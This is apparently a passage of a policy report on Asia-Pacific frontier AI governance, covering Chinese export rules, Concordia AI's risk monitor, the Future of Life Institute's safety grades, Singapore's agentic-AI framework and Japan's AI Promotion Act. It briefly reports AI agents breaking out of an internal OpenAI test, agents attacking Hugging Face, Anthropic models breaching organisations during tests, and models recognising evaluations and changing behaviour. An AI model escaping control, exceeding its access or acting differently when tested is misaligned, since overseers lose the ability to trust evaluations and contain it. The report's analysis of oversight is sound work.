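| Weights are already public | No licence |

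The ministry said companies with an automatic licence could export almost as soon as they reported the transfer. Colville sees the key question as whether the licence will be little more than paperwork or will give officials control over open-source AI. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. If they do, a measure partly justified by safety could temporarily lead them to spend less time on testing.

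An automatic licence could at least give officials notice of a major open-weight release. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Beijing may also introduce "tiered governance" for such models. But the proposed thresholds for large models depend on size and rank, so a small model with dangerous biological knowledge might meet none of them. ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models primarily as a way to protect intellectual property, while the cyber controls are mainly about state security.

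### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China has no single AI safety institute like Britain's. Leading Chinese institutions instead launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the ministry think tank that announced the companies' 2024 pledge. According to MIRI, its leaders include the scientists Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng and Xue Lan, who have all voiced concern about the dangers of superhuman AI.

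The association represents China in international discussions of frontier AI and brings together domestic experts who can advise the government. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI, though they expect domestic challenges and geopolitical tensions to test it.

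Neither Britain's institute nor the Chinese association can punish a developer, but the British institute has its own testing staff and agreements to examine models before release. The Chinese association is a network, and the testing capacity belongs to members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory. A warning from the association's leaders could influence officials but could not by itself delay a release.

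### Could the state move quickly on severe risk?

One view is that China could bind its developers faster than most countries because the procedures already exist. Every major chatbot provider has been through filing, and the CAC can already delay a launch. TC260 could add tests for biological misuse or loss of control to the filing standard without waiting for the legislature. The government can also act quickly. Its labelling rules went from public draft to legal force in about a year, and the export registration duty took effect the day it was announced.

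The other view is that growth and content control come first. TC260's new framework calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), although it also makes preventing safety risks its starting point and goal. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control over very advanced AI a medium-to-low governance priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

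People in the industry seem to have similar priorities. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* describes them as focused on practical matters such as chip restrictions, model filing and content compliance, while many Chinese experts believe the country already has fairly comprehensive AI governance. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, identified six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or more general AI. These policies mainly promoted development but also included provisions on safety testing.

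The rules now in force fit the growth-and-content view better. They let the state stop a chatbot over its answers, but they set no threshold at which a developer must stop training or withhold a model because it has become too dangerous. The think tank's ranking is weaker evidence about the future, because it came before the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings from Xi and the CAC. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker says the government has moved AI safety much higher on its agenda but has not made up its mind about it.

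China's existing rules would only partly suit this task, even if the government were determined to use them. Officials could add questions to the filing tests to catch public chatbots that help with weapons. But they would need access to models much earlier, and enough skilled evaluators to test them, to catch dangerous behaviour during training or a dangerous open-weight release. The agent safety standard could extend the rules towards earlier oversight if it covers internal testing as well as finished products.

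## Independent scorecards and risk monitoring

In much of the Asia-Pacific, no public authority inspects frontier developers for severe risk. Non-government groups do part of that work, but they have no right to enter a company or read its records, so they rely on publicly available models and the documents companies publish. Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, tests the models. Seven experts grade the developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

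### Concordia's risk index

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in 2025, tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, its summary of the platform's first report, Concordia explains that developers' own tests aren't standardised or independently verified, and that one-off outside tests can't track changes over time.

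In each area a model gets a capability score and a safety score. Capability tests measure whether the model could help someone do harm. Safety tests measure whether it refuses to help, or whether it is honest. The table lists some of the tests and their results from the 2025 report.

| Test | Score it informs | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Capability | Knowledge useful in cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
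| CyBench | Capability | Solving hacking challenges | Top score rose from 25 to 40 in a year |
| BioLP-Bench | Capability | Troubleshooting biological lab protocols | Four models beat human experts |
| SOSBench-Bio | Safety | Refusing harmful biological requests | 15% of models refused more than 80% of requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| StrongReject | Safety | Resisting 31 jailbreaks (tricks to get past a model's refusals) | 40% of models scored above 80 |
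| MASK | Safety | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

Concordia combines the two scores into a Risk Index, which is highest for a capable model with weak safeguards. A simple formula, used here only for illustration, multiplies the capability score by the share of the safety score that the model is missing. A model with a capability score of 50 and a safety score of 80 out of 100 is missing 20%, so its index is 50 × 0.2 = 10. If its successor has a capability score of 75 and the same safety score, the index rises by half to 75 × 0.2 = 15, although the safeguards are no worse. If the successor's safety score also drops to 40, the index reaches 75 × 0.6 = 45.

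Concordia found the milder version of this pattern in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. They scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

A single index also hides the difference between safeguards and capability, which matters for open-weight models. The GPT and Claude families had low indices in all four areas, yet OpenAI's o4-mini was one of the four models that beat human experts at troubleshooting lab protocols. Their low indices therefore reflect strong safeguards rather than limited dangerous capability. Those safeguards are reassuring if the model stays on the developer's servers, but users can undo the safety training of a model they have downloaded. For an open-weight model, the capability score is therefore a better guide to the worst case than the index.

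### What the monitor found in 2025 and 2026

In the first report, Concordia compared the highest index any model had reached with the record a year earlier. The record rose 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. A record can't fall, so it would keep rising even if only one developer became more careless while the others improved.

The results for individual developers were more mixed. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in the cyber, biological and chemical indices, which fell with later models. Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply on biological risk, and xAI's Grok on loss of control. Open-weight and closed models were generally similar in capability and safety, although the strongest were mostly closed.

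On 29 May 2026, Concordia AI published its report for the first quarter, which concluded that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety on loss of control had stagnated. The misuse safeguards had plenty of room to improve, because many models answered harmful biological questions in 2025.

Developers may also find misuse easier to work on than loss of control. A request for help with a pathogen is fairly recognisable, so a developer can train a model to refuse it and count the refusals. Loss of control involves no such obvious request. Concordia treats honesty as an early indicator of this risk because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions, but a model could answer a set of questions honestly and still exceed its authority during a long task.

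In a more alarming update on 12 August, Concordia announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold". It had launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai AI conference on 19 July, so comparing these figures with earlier ones requires checking whether the tests or the scale changed, since either could move an index without any change in the models.

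Still, a sharp rise would fit what developers were reporting about their own models that month. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at hacking. Both companies acted under their own policies, and crossing Concordia's threshold does not oblige a developer to do anything.

### Grading the companies

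The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026, covering nine companies and evidence available by 3 June. The index has 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- Current harms covers public safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents and military use.
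- Safety frameworks covers how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk.
- Existential safety covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, and research toward that.
- Governance and accountability covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers published specifications, voluntary commitments, incident reports and positions on regulation.

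The institute collects public documents and benchmark results, and sends each company a survey. Seven experts then review the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain. The panel includes the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, and Yi Zeng, a leader of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Each member decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their assessments and keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts behind a C agreed or disagreed widely.

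These are the grades for the American and Chinese companies. The ninth company, France's Mistral, came last.

| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
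| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

The scores use the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0. Z.ai's six letter grades convert to 0, 1.7, 0.7, 0, 0 and 1.0, which average 0.57. Its published score is higher, at 0.88, presumably because the institute averages the panel's numbers before rounding them down to letters. An F can therefore correspond to a score above zero, such as xAI's 0.65.

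Small differences in score can also change a letter grade. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in this edition, but its score was only 0.02 below the C+ boundary. DeepSeek's fall from D to F is harder to explain by rounding, since its score was well below the 0.7 needed for a D-.

### Weak practice or weak disclosure?

All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, but they may still have tested their models for dangerous capabilities. The panel judges the evidence it can see, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing looks much like one that doesn't test. SemiAnalysis reviewed Chinese developers' releases and found that they publish very little.

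The grades for current harms depend less on what a company discloses, because four of the nine indicators are benchmarks that outsiders can run. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- in this domain, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ahead of Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute described Alibaba's benchmark results as "stronger-than-expected" in its summary of progress. Disclosure therefore seems to explain at least part of the gap between these two companies and the American leaders. DeepSeek's D- suggests weaker practice as well as weaker disclosure, though the domain also covers matters such as privacy and military use.

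The survey lets companies fill the gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it. The other four did not, and all four are among the five lowest-ranked companies, but answering does not guarantee a good grade. Z.ai's overall score is almost identical to that of Alibaba, which did not answer. Z.ai scored lower than Alibaba on governance, where the panel found no clear structure and no channel for whistleblowers at Z.ai.

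Poor disclosure is a problem for a host government even if a company's private practice is good, because Australian officials can't rely on a test whose results they have never seen. But poor disclosure can be fixed faster than a lack of testing, since a company with good tests could publish them within weeks, while one without tests would need to hire people and build them.

Some indicators suit Western companies better. The information-sharing domain includes the G7's reporting process, the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments, but not the Chinese industry's own 2024 commitments. Including them might have helped DeepSeek and Alibaba a little, but it could hardly have raised their low grades for risk assessment, because the Chinese commitments don't explicitly require companies to publish test results.

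The panel also marked Chinese companies down for relying on the state, describing deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity" on existential safety. The criticism is fair because China's binding rules deal mainly with content and set no threshold for withholding a dangerous model. Relying on regulation can still be reasonable where the law is strict, since a company that obeys such a law could be safer than one that writes an impressive policy and ignores it.

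### Limits of testing from outside

Because the benchmarks are public, other groups can easily repeat the tests and check Concordia's results, but developers can also train on the questions or on very similar ones. A rising refusal rate could mean that a model has become more cautious in general, or that it has learned to recognise one kind of question.

The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts, warns that some models can now distinguish a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. It describes an "evaluation gap" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026), meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict real-world risk.

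A benchmark can also understate the protection around a closed model. The developer may watch accounts for suspicious patterns and ban users who misuse its service, and asking the model a list of dangerous questions would not reveal how well that works.

The attack on Hugging Face shows the limits of a good score. In 2025 Concordia gave the GPT family a consistently low risk index for loss of control. That result was not necessarily wrong, because the agents in the attack ran on later models and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. But a test of whether one model answers honestly can reveal little about how hundreds of agents will act when they work together using software tools.

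Document reviews have a different weakness because they can reward good writing. The institute tries to correct for this by also grading a company's record. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably, but the panel objected that the company was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute can only grade conduct that has become public, however. Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests going back to April, but the company disclosed this on 30 July, eight weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

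Reviewers can also give similar documents very different marks. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework 34%, while the institute's panel gave it a B-. Anthropic had rewritten its policy between the two reviews and removed its general commitment to pause, so an improved policy is unlikely to explain the higher mark. More likely, the two groups disagreed about what a good framework should contain. Both put Anthropic first, which suggests the rankings are more dependable than the marks. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

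### Partners, campaigns and replies

Concordia describes itself as an independent social enterprise, but it works closely with developers. It wrote its risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had contributors from both Concordia and Z.ai, extended that work to open weights. It left loss of control out of its list of risks, although Concordia had reported in May that safety in that area was stagnating.

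Tse and colleagues say they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes loss of control worse, and they promise to add it to their list if such evidence appears. That reason is defensible, but Z.ai publishes open weights, so it also benefits from a shorter list. A group that needs developers' cooperation may hesitate to criticise them, even if nobody asks it to hold back. Concordia's use of public tests offers some protection, because another group could repeat a test and show that a partner's score was too high.

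The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the grades it gives, because it campaigns for regulation that poor grades would seem to support. The news page that carries its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* also lists a multimillion-dollar American campaign for AI rules, which the institute launched in early 2026. Companies get credit on one of the institute's 37 indicators for answering its own survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, though a company could run excellent tests without doing either.

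The panel is independent of the companies, but some members hold strong public positions. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress toward credible safety plans "scandalous", and Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a group that advocates regulation. These views don't discredit the grades, because experts who worry about a risk are often the ones who have studied it most, but they are a good reason to read the evidence behind a grade before relying on it.

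Some of the sharpest disputes have been over military use. The panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. Asked about Anthropic's possible role in one such strike, Amodei conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that the use did not violate Anthropic's red lines, because a person had made the final decision. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations that they have ties to China's military.

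### Did the scores change anything?

There is little evidence that either effort has changed what developers do. The most direct effect is on disclosure. Five companies answered the Future of Life Institute's 34-question survey, which covers subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of models inside the company. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the panel noted that xAI and Z.ai had shared more about their risk assessments than in the previous edition. Competition for grades may have encouraged them, but both companies' overall grades fell in the next edition.

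Companies have also published more frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. But the Seoul pledge's February 2025 deadline is a simpler explanation for the increase than pressure from scorecards. The institute itself links the latest updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

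In July 2026 it advised the Chinese companies to publish full safety frameworks. Z.ai helped write the open-weight framework in November, and DeepSeek released a summary of its policy in December. The timing suggests the advice may have influenced them, but DeepSeek had other reasons to act, because its models were becoming more dangerous and officials had proposed export controls on the strongest ones. The framework Z.ai helped write is guidance for developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to anything about its own releases.

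The American companies are a clearer test because the institute asked them for specific changes. It asked Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause, but under the policy in force since July, whether Anthropic delays still depends largely on what its competitors do. It asked OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before that internal use became widespread. Later that month, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test. The institute had already identified a closely related weakness, but OpenAI extended its monitoring only after the attack.

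Governments could also use the results, especially those without their own testers. A ministry choosing an AI supplier could ask Alibaba what tests it has run but not published, or ask any developer to explain a poor score on jailbreaks. The institute has worked with American officials on other matters. In March 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with it on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. That partnership grew out of concern about chatbots and families rather than the institute's grades for frontier developers.

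Concordia AI has contacts with public bodies in Asia. In December 2024, before it launched the monitor, it held a closed workshop on safety testing with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. More than 20 specialists discussed how countries might agree on testing methods.

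## Singapore's voluntary testing and guidance

Singapore has no general AI law. Its officials write guidance with companies, build tools for testing AI systems, and leave regulators in fields such as finance to use their existing powers. Most of this guidance is for organisations that use AI, and very little applies to developers of frontier models.

### The framework for agents

Singapore's most detailed guidance on AI agents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital and media industries, published it in January 2026 and expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

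IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself. An agent that can only read a database can't corrupt it, however freely it plans its work, but one that can also change the records could do damage even while following a fixed procedure. IMDA advises organisations to consider both, and whether they could undo the agent's mistakes, before giving it a task. For example, a wrongly scheduled meeting is easier to fix than an email already sent to a client.

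An organisation should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. In the May version, IMDA prefers limits built into the software to instructions in a prompt, because an agent may forget an instruction or find a way around it. Each agent should have its own identity, linked to a responsible person or department. Users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. For example, a clerk without access to the payroll file should not be able to get it through an agent.

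IMDA suggests that a person approve an agent's actions when they are high-stakes or irreversible, such as making payments or permanently deleting data, or when they are unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It accepts that people cannot check every step when agents work at scale, and warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. Requests for approval should therefore be short and clear. The May version adds that organisations can monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since a reviewer who approves hundreds of requests within a second or two each is probably not reading them.

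The technical controls begin before launch, when organisations should test whether the agent completes its task, follows company procedures, uses the right tools and copes with errors. They should repeat the tests many times, because an agent may handle the same task differently each time. They should then release the agent gradually, log its actions and set alerts. The most serious alerts should halt the agent until a person has reviewed them.

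Singapore's technology agency, GovTech, took this approach with coding agents. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* explains that GovTech first let only its own employees use the agents, on low-risk systems and without external tools, while it built central logging and tested the safeguards against attack.

Finally, the people who use an agent share responsibility for it. The organisation should tell customers that they are dealing with an agent, what it is allowed to do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training to spot common failures, and enough practice to stay skilled at the tasks the agents are taking over.

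### A worked example

Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, replaced its internal IT helpdesk system with an agent. Before launch, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos used the scores to sort every request into one of three tiers, shown here with the number of requests per thousand it would expect in each.

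| Tier | Examples | Requests per 1,000 | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests | 600 | Resolve the request once the user confirms, with biweekly audits of a sample |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | Failed connections between systems, accounting updates | 300 | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
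| 3. High severity, hard to reverse | Security changes, permission changes, new software releases | 100 | Nothing |

An engineer therefore sees 400 of every 1,000 requests before any action is taken. Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and saves it $121,000 a year in licence fees.

The weak point is the line between the tiers, because access requests (Tier 1) and permission changes (Tier 3) can look much alike. If the agent mistook a request for sensitive permissions for a routine access request, no engineer would see it until an audit, and then only if the request was in the sample. Dayos's claim that everything in Tier 1 is fully reversible is too strong, because cancelling access wouldn't undo the disclosure of a confidential file that someone had already read.

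Dayos, which sells the platform the agent runs on, supplied the account itself. IMDA had asked companies for case studies of good practice, so readers can't tell from the published examples how often companies that follow the guidance still have accidents.

### AI Verify and outside testers

Singapore has been building tools for checking AI systems since 2022, when IMDA and the country's privacy regulator launched AI Verify. According to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in Singapore and Hong Kong* (2026), it combines a testing framework with software that helps companies assess their systems against 11 governance principles. AI Verify produces a standardised report, which the law firm HSF Kramer describes as a way to promote transparency with regulators and others.

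Under the basic arrangement, a company tests its own system. It can also use an outside tester through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government scheme that matches companies building or using generative AI with specialist testers, according to Legal 500. An outside tester is less likely to overlook an unfavorable result, but participation is still voluntary.

Singapore also planned to launch a programme by the third quarter of 2026 to accredit firms that show they can test AI systems competently, including by attacking the systems to find weaknesses. Accreditation would help buyers choose a tester, but it would not certify that any system the firm tested was safe.

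A bad test result has no automatic legal consequence. The company can fix the system, launch it anyway or keep the report to itself, unless a contract or a sector's rules require more. Pressure to act on the results therefore has to come from customers. A hospital could refuse to buy a diagnostic tool without a satisfactory report, and if enough hospitals did so, companies would have to test their tools to sell them. Officials are trying to make such demands easier by standardising the tests. They have proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, and IMDA is writing guidelines for testing AI agents.

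These checks apply to finished products, so a customer service chatbot could do well on transparency and fairness even if its underlying model were capable of helping someone make a biological weapon.

### A joint test in ten languages

Singapore's AI Safety Institute has tested models with its counterparts abroad. In 2025 it led an exercise with participants from Japan, Australia, South Korea, Canada, Kenya, Britain, France and the European Union to find out whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu, Korean and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both an AI model and people graded the answers.

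The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI grader and the human graders sometimes disagreed. Developers often rely on automated grading to test at scale, and an automated grader that misreads Telugu could pass an answer that a Telugu speaker would find obviously dangerous. The institutes concluded that testers need culturally appropriate translations and clearer instructions for human graders.

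This is useful work for a region with so many languages, and few companies would do it for the smaller ones unprompted. But the exercise was designed to improve testing methods and did not decide whether anyone could release a model. Both models were also open-weight, so the institutes didn't need a developer's agreement, which they would need to examine a closed model before release.

### Who has to act on frontier risk

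On 15 April 2026 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore responded to a new kind of frontier model with its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*. Days earlier, Anthropic had begun testing Claude Mythos with about 50 companies, and the model had reportedly found flaws in major browsers and operating systems, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Cybersecurity alert in S'pore as Claude maker Anthropic tests new AI model*. The agency warned that such models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack from months to hours, though it had no sign at that point that anyone was misusing them.

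It told organisations to fix serious flaws in systems connected to the internet, require administrators to log in with more than a password, and take poorly protected test systems offline. In the longer term, it said, they should divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest, install security updates faster, and use AI to look for their own weaknesses.

This was sensible advice, and organisations could follow it whichever developer's model the attackers used. But the agency asked nothing of the developers. A small clinic in Singapore had to prepare for a more dangerous internet, while Anthropic had no duty under the advisory to warn the clinic or share its test results with the agency.

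IMDA took much the same approach in its May case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run as a personal assistant. It observed that OpenClaw had limited security controls and permissive default settings. It advised users to tighten the settings, keep the agent off devices that hold sensitive data, and test the restrictions by trying to break them. Safer defaults from the developer would have protected users who never read the guidance.

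Officials do give orders where they already have power. *Singapore mobilizes whole-of-country response to frontier AI cyber threats* (Galvez, 2026) reports that in May, Singapore directed operators of critical infrastructure and telecommunications networks to strengthen their cybersecurity. The direction went to likely victims of an attack because those are the companies Singapore supervises.

Finance follows the same pattern. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the central bank and financial regulator, has consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. In March 2026 it published a handbook from Project MindForge that covers the responsibilities of boards and senior managers, lists of the AI a firm uses, and the risks of relying on outside suppliers. Mayer Brown reports that the handbook recommends recording every AI agent, its tools and its access rights, and requiring human approval for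 riskier actions.

Banks, which the authority already supervises, can demand better terms from their AI suppliers. IMDA similarly advises anyone using another company's agent to ask for disclosures and security features, and to find an alternative or limit the agent's role if the supplier won't provide them. A large bank has some influence over OpenAI or Anthropic, but a small business will usually have to accept the standard contract.

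### Why officials prefer guidance

In July 2026, the member of parliament Alex Yeo asked Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) what level of AI risk would justify regulation. MDDI (2026) replied that this depends on how people use the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. Many laws already apply to AI. For example, police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against scams that involve AI. Employers that use AI to choose staff will also have to comply with the forthcoming Workplace Fairness Act.

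The ministry also sees guidelines as a way to learn. Some are voluntary at first, and companies' experience with them helps regulators decide what to do later. Guidelines appeal to officials because they can be revised quickly. IMDA updated its framework for AI agents within four months to cover the risks that arise when many agents work together and to add advice on automation bias. Parliament would have struggled to amend a detailed statute at that pace.

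Singapore also has an economic reason to offer guidance. It wants businesses to adopt AI, and clear advice on managing the risks may make them more willing to do so. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes the ministry's approach as putting guardrails in place while leaving space for innovation.

Officials can legislate when they see a specific gap. Lim notes in *Assurance as Infrastructure* that parliament has passed narrow laws within weeks, including one on election deepfakes. This is reasonable evidence that Singapore is willing to regulate, but weaker evidence that it would act in time on severe risks. An election has a known date and officials could see the deepfakes coming, whereas a law passed weeks after a major cyberattack would be too late for the first victims.

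### What guidance cannot do

Yeo also asked whether the government would require human oversight of automated decisions that seriously affect people. The ministry promised to keep studying the matter but didn't commit to such a rule or name a threshold for regulation. The main objection to Singapore's approach is that its guidance gives officials no power to compel disclosure or to inspect or punish developers. These powers matter most when a company doesn't want to cooperate.

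If a foreign developer found that its new model could break into hospital networks and released it in Singapore, IMDA's framework would not require the developer to disclose the finding. The AI Safety Institute could test the model but could not demand the company's internal records, and a poor result would carry no fine. Other laws might apply once the model caused harm, such as by exposing personal data. A hospital that used the model would be responsible for its own agents. OpenAI's agreement with AI Singapore to develop regional language datasets does not address these limits.

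Even with a law, Singapore would find it hard to inspect computers in California or Hangzhou. But some duties are easier to impose on foreign companies than others. A requirement to report serious incidents that affect people in Singapore would be a small burden on developers, and few would leave the market to avoid it. The argument that small countries lack leverage is therefore stronger against licensing frontier models than against requiring prompt disclosure.

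Vietnam's binding AI Law, in effect since 1 March 2026, classifies AI systems as high, medium or low risk and places duties on the companies that develop, supply or use them, including foreign companies active in Vietnam. Systems already in use have at least a year to comply, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly officials will enforce the law. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which Southeast Asian governments endorsed in 2024, is much closer to Singapore's approach. It offers companies voluntary advice and lets each country decide what to adopt, so ASEAN members such as Vietnam can still pass their own laws. Singapore leads the regional working group on AI governance.

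## Japan's AI law without fines

Japan, unlike Singapore, has a general AI law, but companies can't be fined under it. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act directs the government to promote AI and lets officials investigate and advise companies, whereas South Korea's law places binding duties on developers. In November 2026 the Japanese government outlined amendments that would add duties and penalties for providers of the most capable AI services, but parliament has not yet received a bill.

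### What the Act asks of developers

Most of the Act's 28 articles instruct the government to take steps such as funding research, sharing computing facilities and training specialists. One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) points out that only Article 7 in substance addresses companies. In Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), that article says anyone who develops, sells or uses AI in business "must cooperate" with government measures under the Act. It also encourages companies to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries.

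The Act defines AI broadly enough to cover both a stock-control program and a frontier model. It has no compute threshold and no separate duties for the most capable models.

Article 16 gives the government its main power over companies. Officials collect information about how people develop and use AI, and analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights. They can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The article doesn't expressly let them demand documents, enter a company's premises or order it to withdraw a model.

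The Act doesn't expressly mention naming companies either, but lawyers and officials think the government can name them. ASCII.jp's *AI法案、柔軟規制で国会審議へ* (2025) suggests that the power to provide information covers publishing a company's name. The Cabinet Office lists "guidance, advice and announcement" in its English outline of the Act, and Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes public disclosure as an option. Bad publicity is therefore the closest thing to a punishment under the Act.

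This power is better suited to harm that has already happened than to severe risk. If officials suspected that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, they could study the matter and ask the developer about it. But Article 16 refers to rights that someone has infringed, and it is unclear how much pressure officials could put on a developer before anyone was hurt.

### The plan, the guidelines and the AI Safety Institute

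The Act leaves most of the detail to non-binding guidelines. Article 13 requires guidelines that follow international norms, and the AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, adopted them in December 2025. Two ministries also publish AI Business Guidelines. TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, notes that the March 2026 edition was the first to deal explicitly with agents and AI that controls machines. One Asia Lawyers Group warns companies not to ignore these documents just because the Act has no penalties, since together they set the standard of conduct in practice.

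Article 18 of the Act requires a national AI Basic Plan. The cabinet adopted the first in December 2025 and revised it on 14 July 2026, partly because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, according to The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. Computer Weekly reported that the June draft called for inspections of key government systems and continued warnings to operators of critical infrastructure. In the final plan, the government also promised to review Japan's AI rules constantly, including the Act.

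The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business group, complained that the government gave the public less than a week to comment on the draft. It asked for about a month and said it had made a similar complaint about the Article 13 guidelines. Officials may miss practical problems if companies have only a few days to point them out.

The revised plan gives a larger role to Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. The institute evaluates models and works with its foreign counterparts and with Anthropic. In February 2026, two months before Mythos appeared, officials were already discussing how to strengthen it, according to a Cabinet Office paper. TIMEWELL reports a plan to expand it to about 200 staff, comparable to Britain's institute. The expansion would not give it the right to see a model that a developer wants to keep private.

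### Grok, and the companies that refused to answer

An early test of the government's influence involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, without those people's consent. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to stop this, and in mid-January the minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, warned that the government would consider legal measures if nothing improved. That same week, about a fortnight after the images first drew wide attention, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

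Japan deserves little of the credit for this, since X had good reasons to act regardless. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok, and Britain's regulator had opened an investigation that could lead to a fine.

The episode is also a poor guide to severe risk. Anyone could see the images, so officials didn't need xAI to tell them about the problem. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may be the only one that knows about it, and the government then depends on the developer to answer honestly.

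Some companies have refused to answer government inquiries under Article 16. A Cabinet Office working group recorded their lack of cooperation in an outline of possible reforms on 18 November 2026, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The outline doesn't identify the companies or the inquiries, so the refusals may have had nothing to do with frontier models. But they are the best available evidence of how the Act works when companies don't cooperate. The duty to cooperate wasn't enough to make these companies answer, and the working group didn't respond by naming them.

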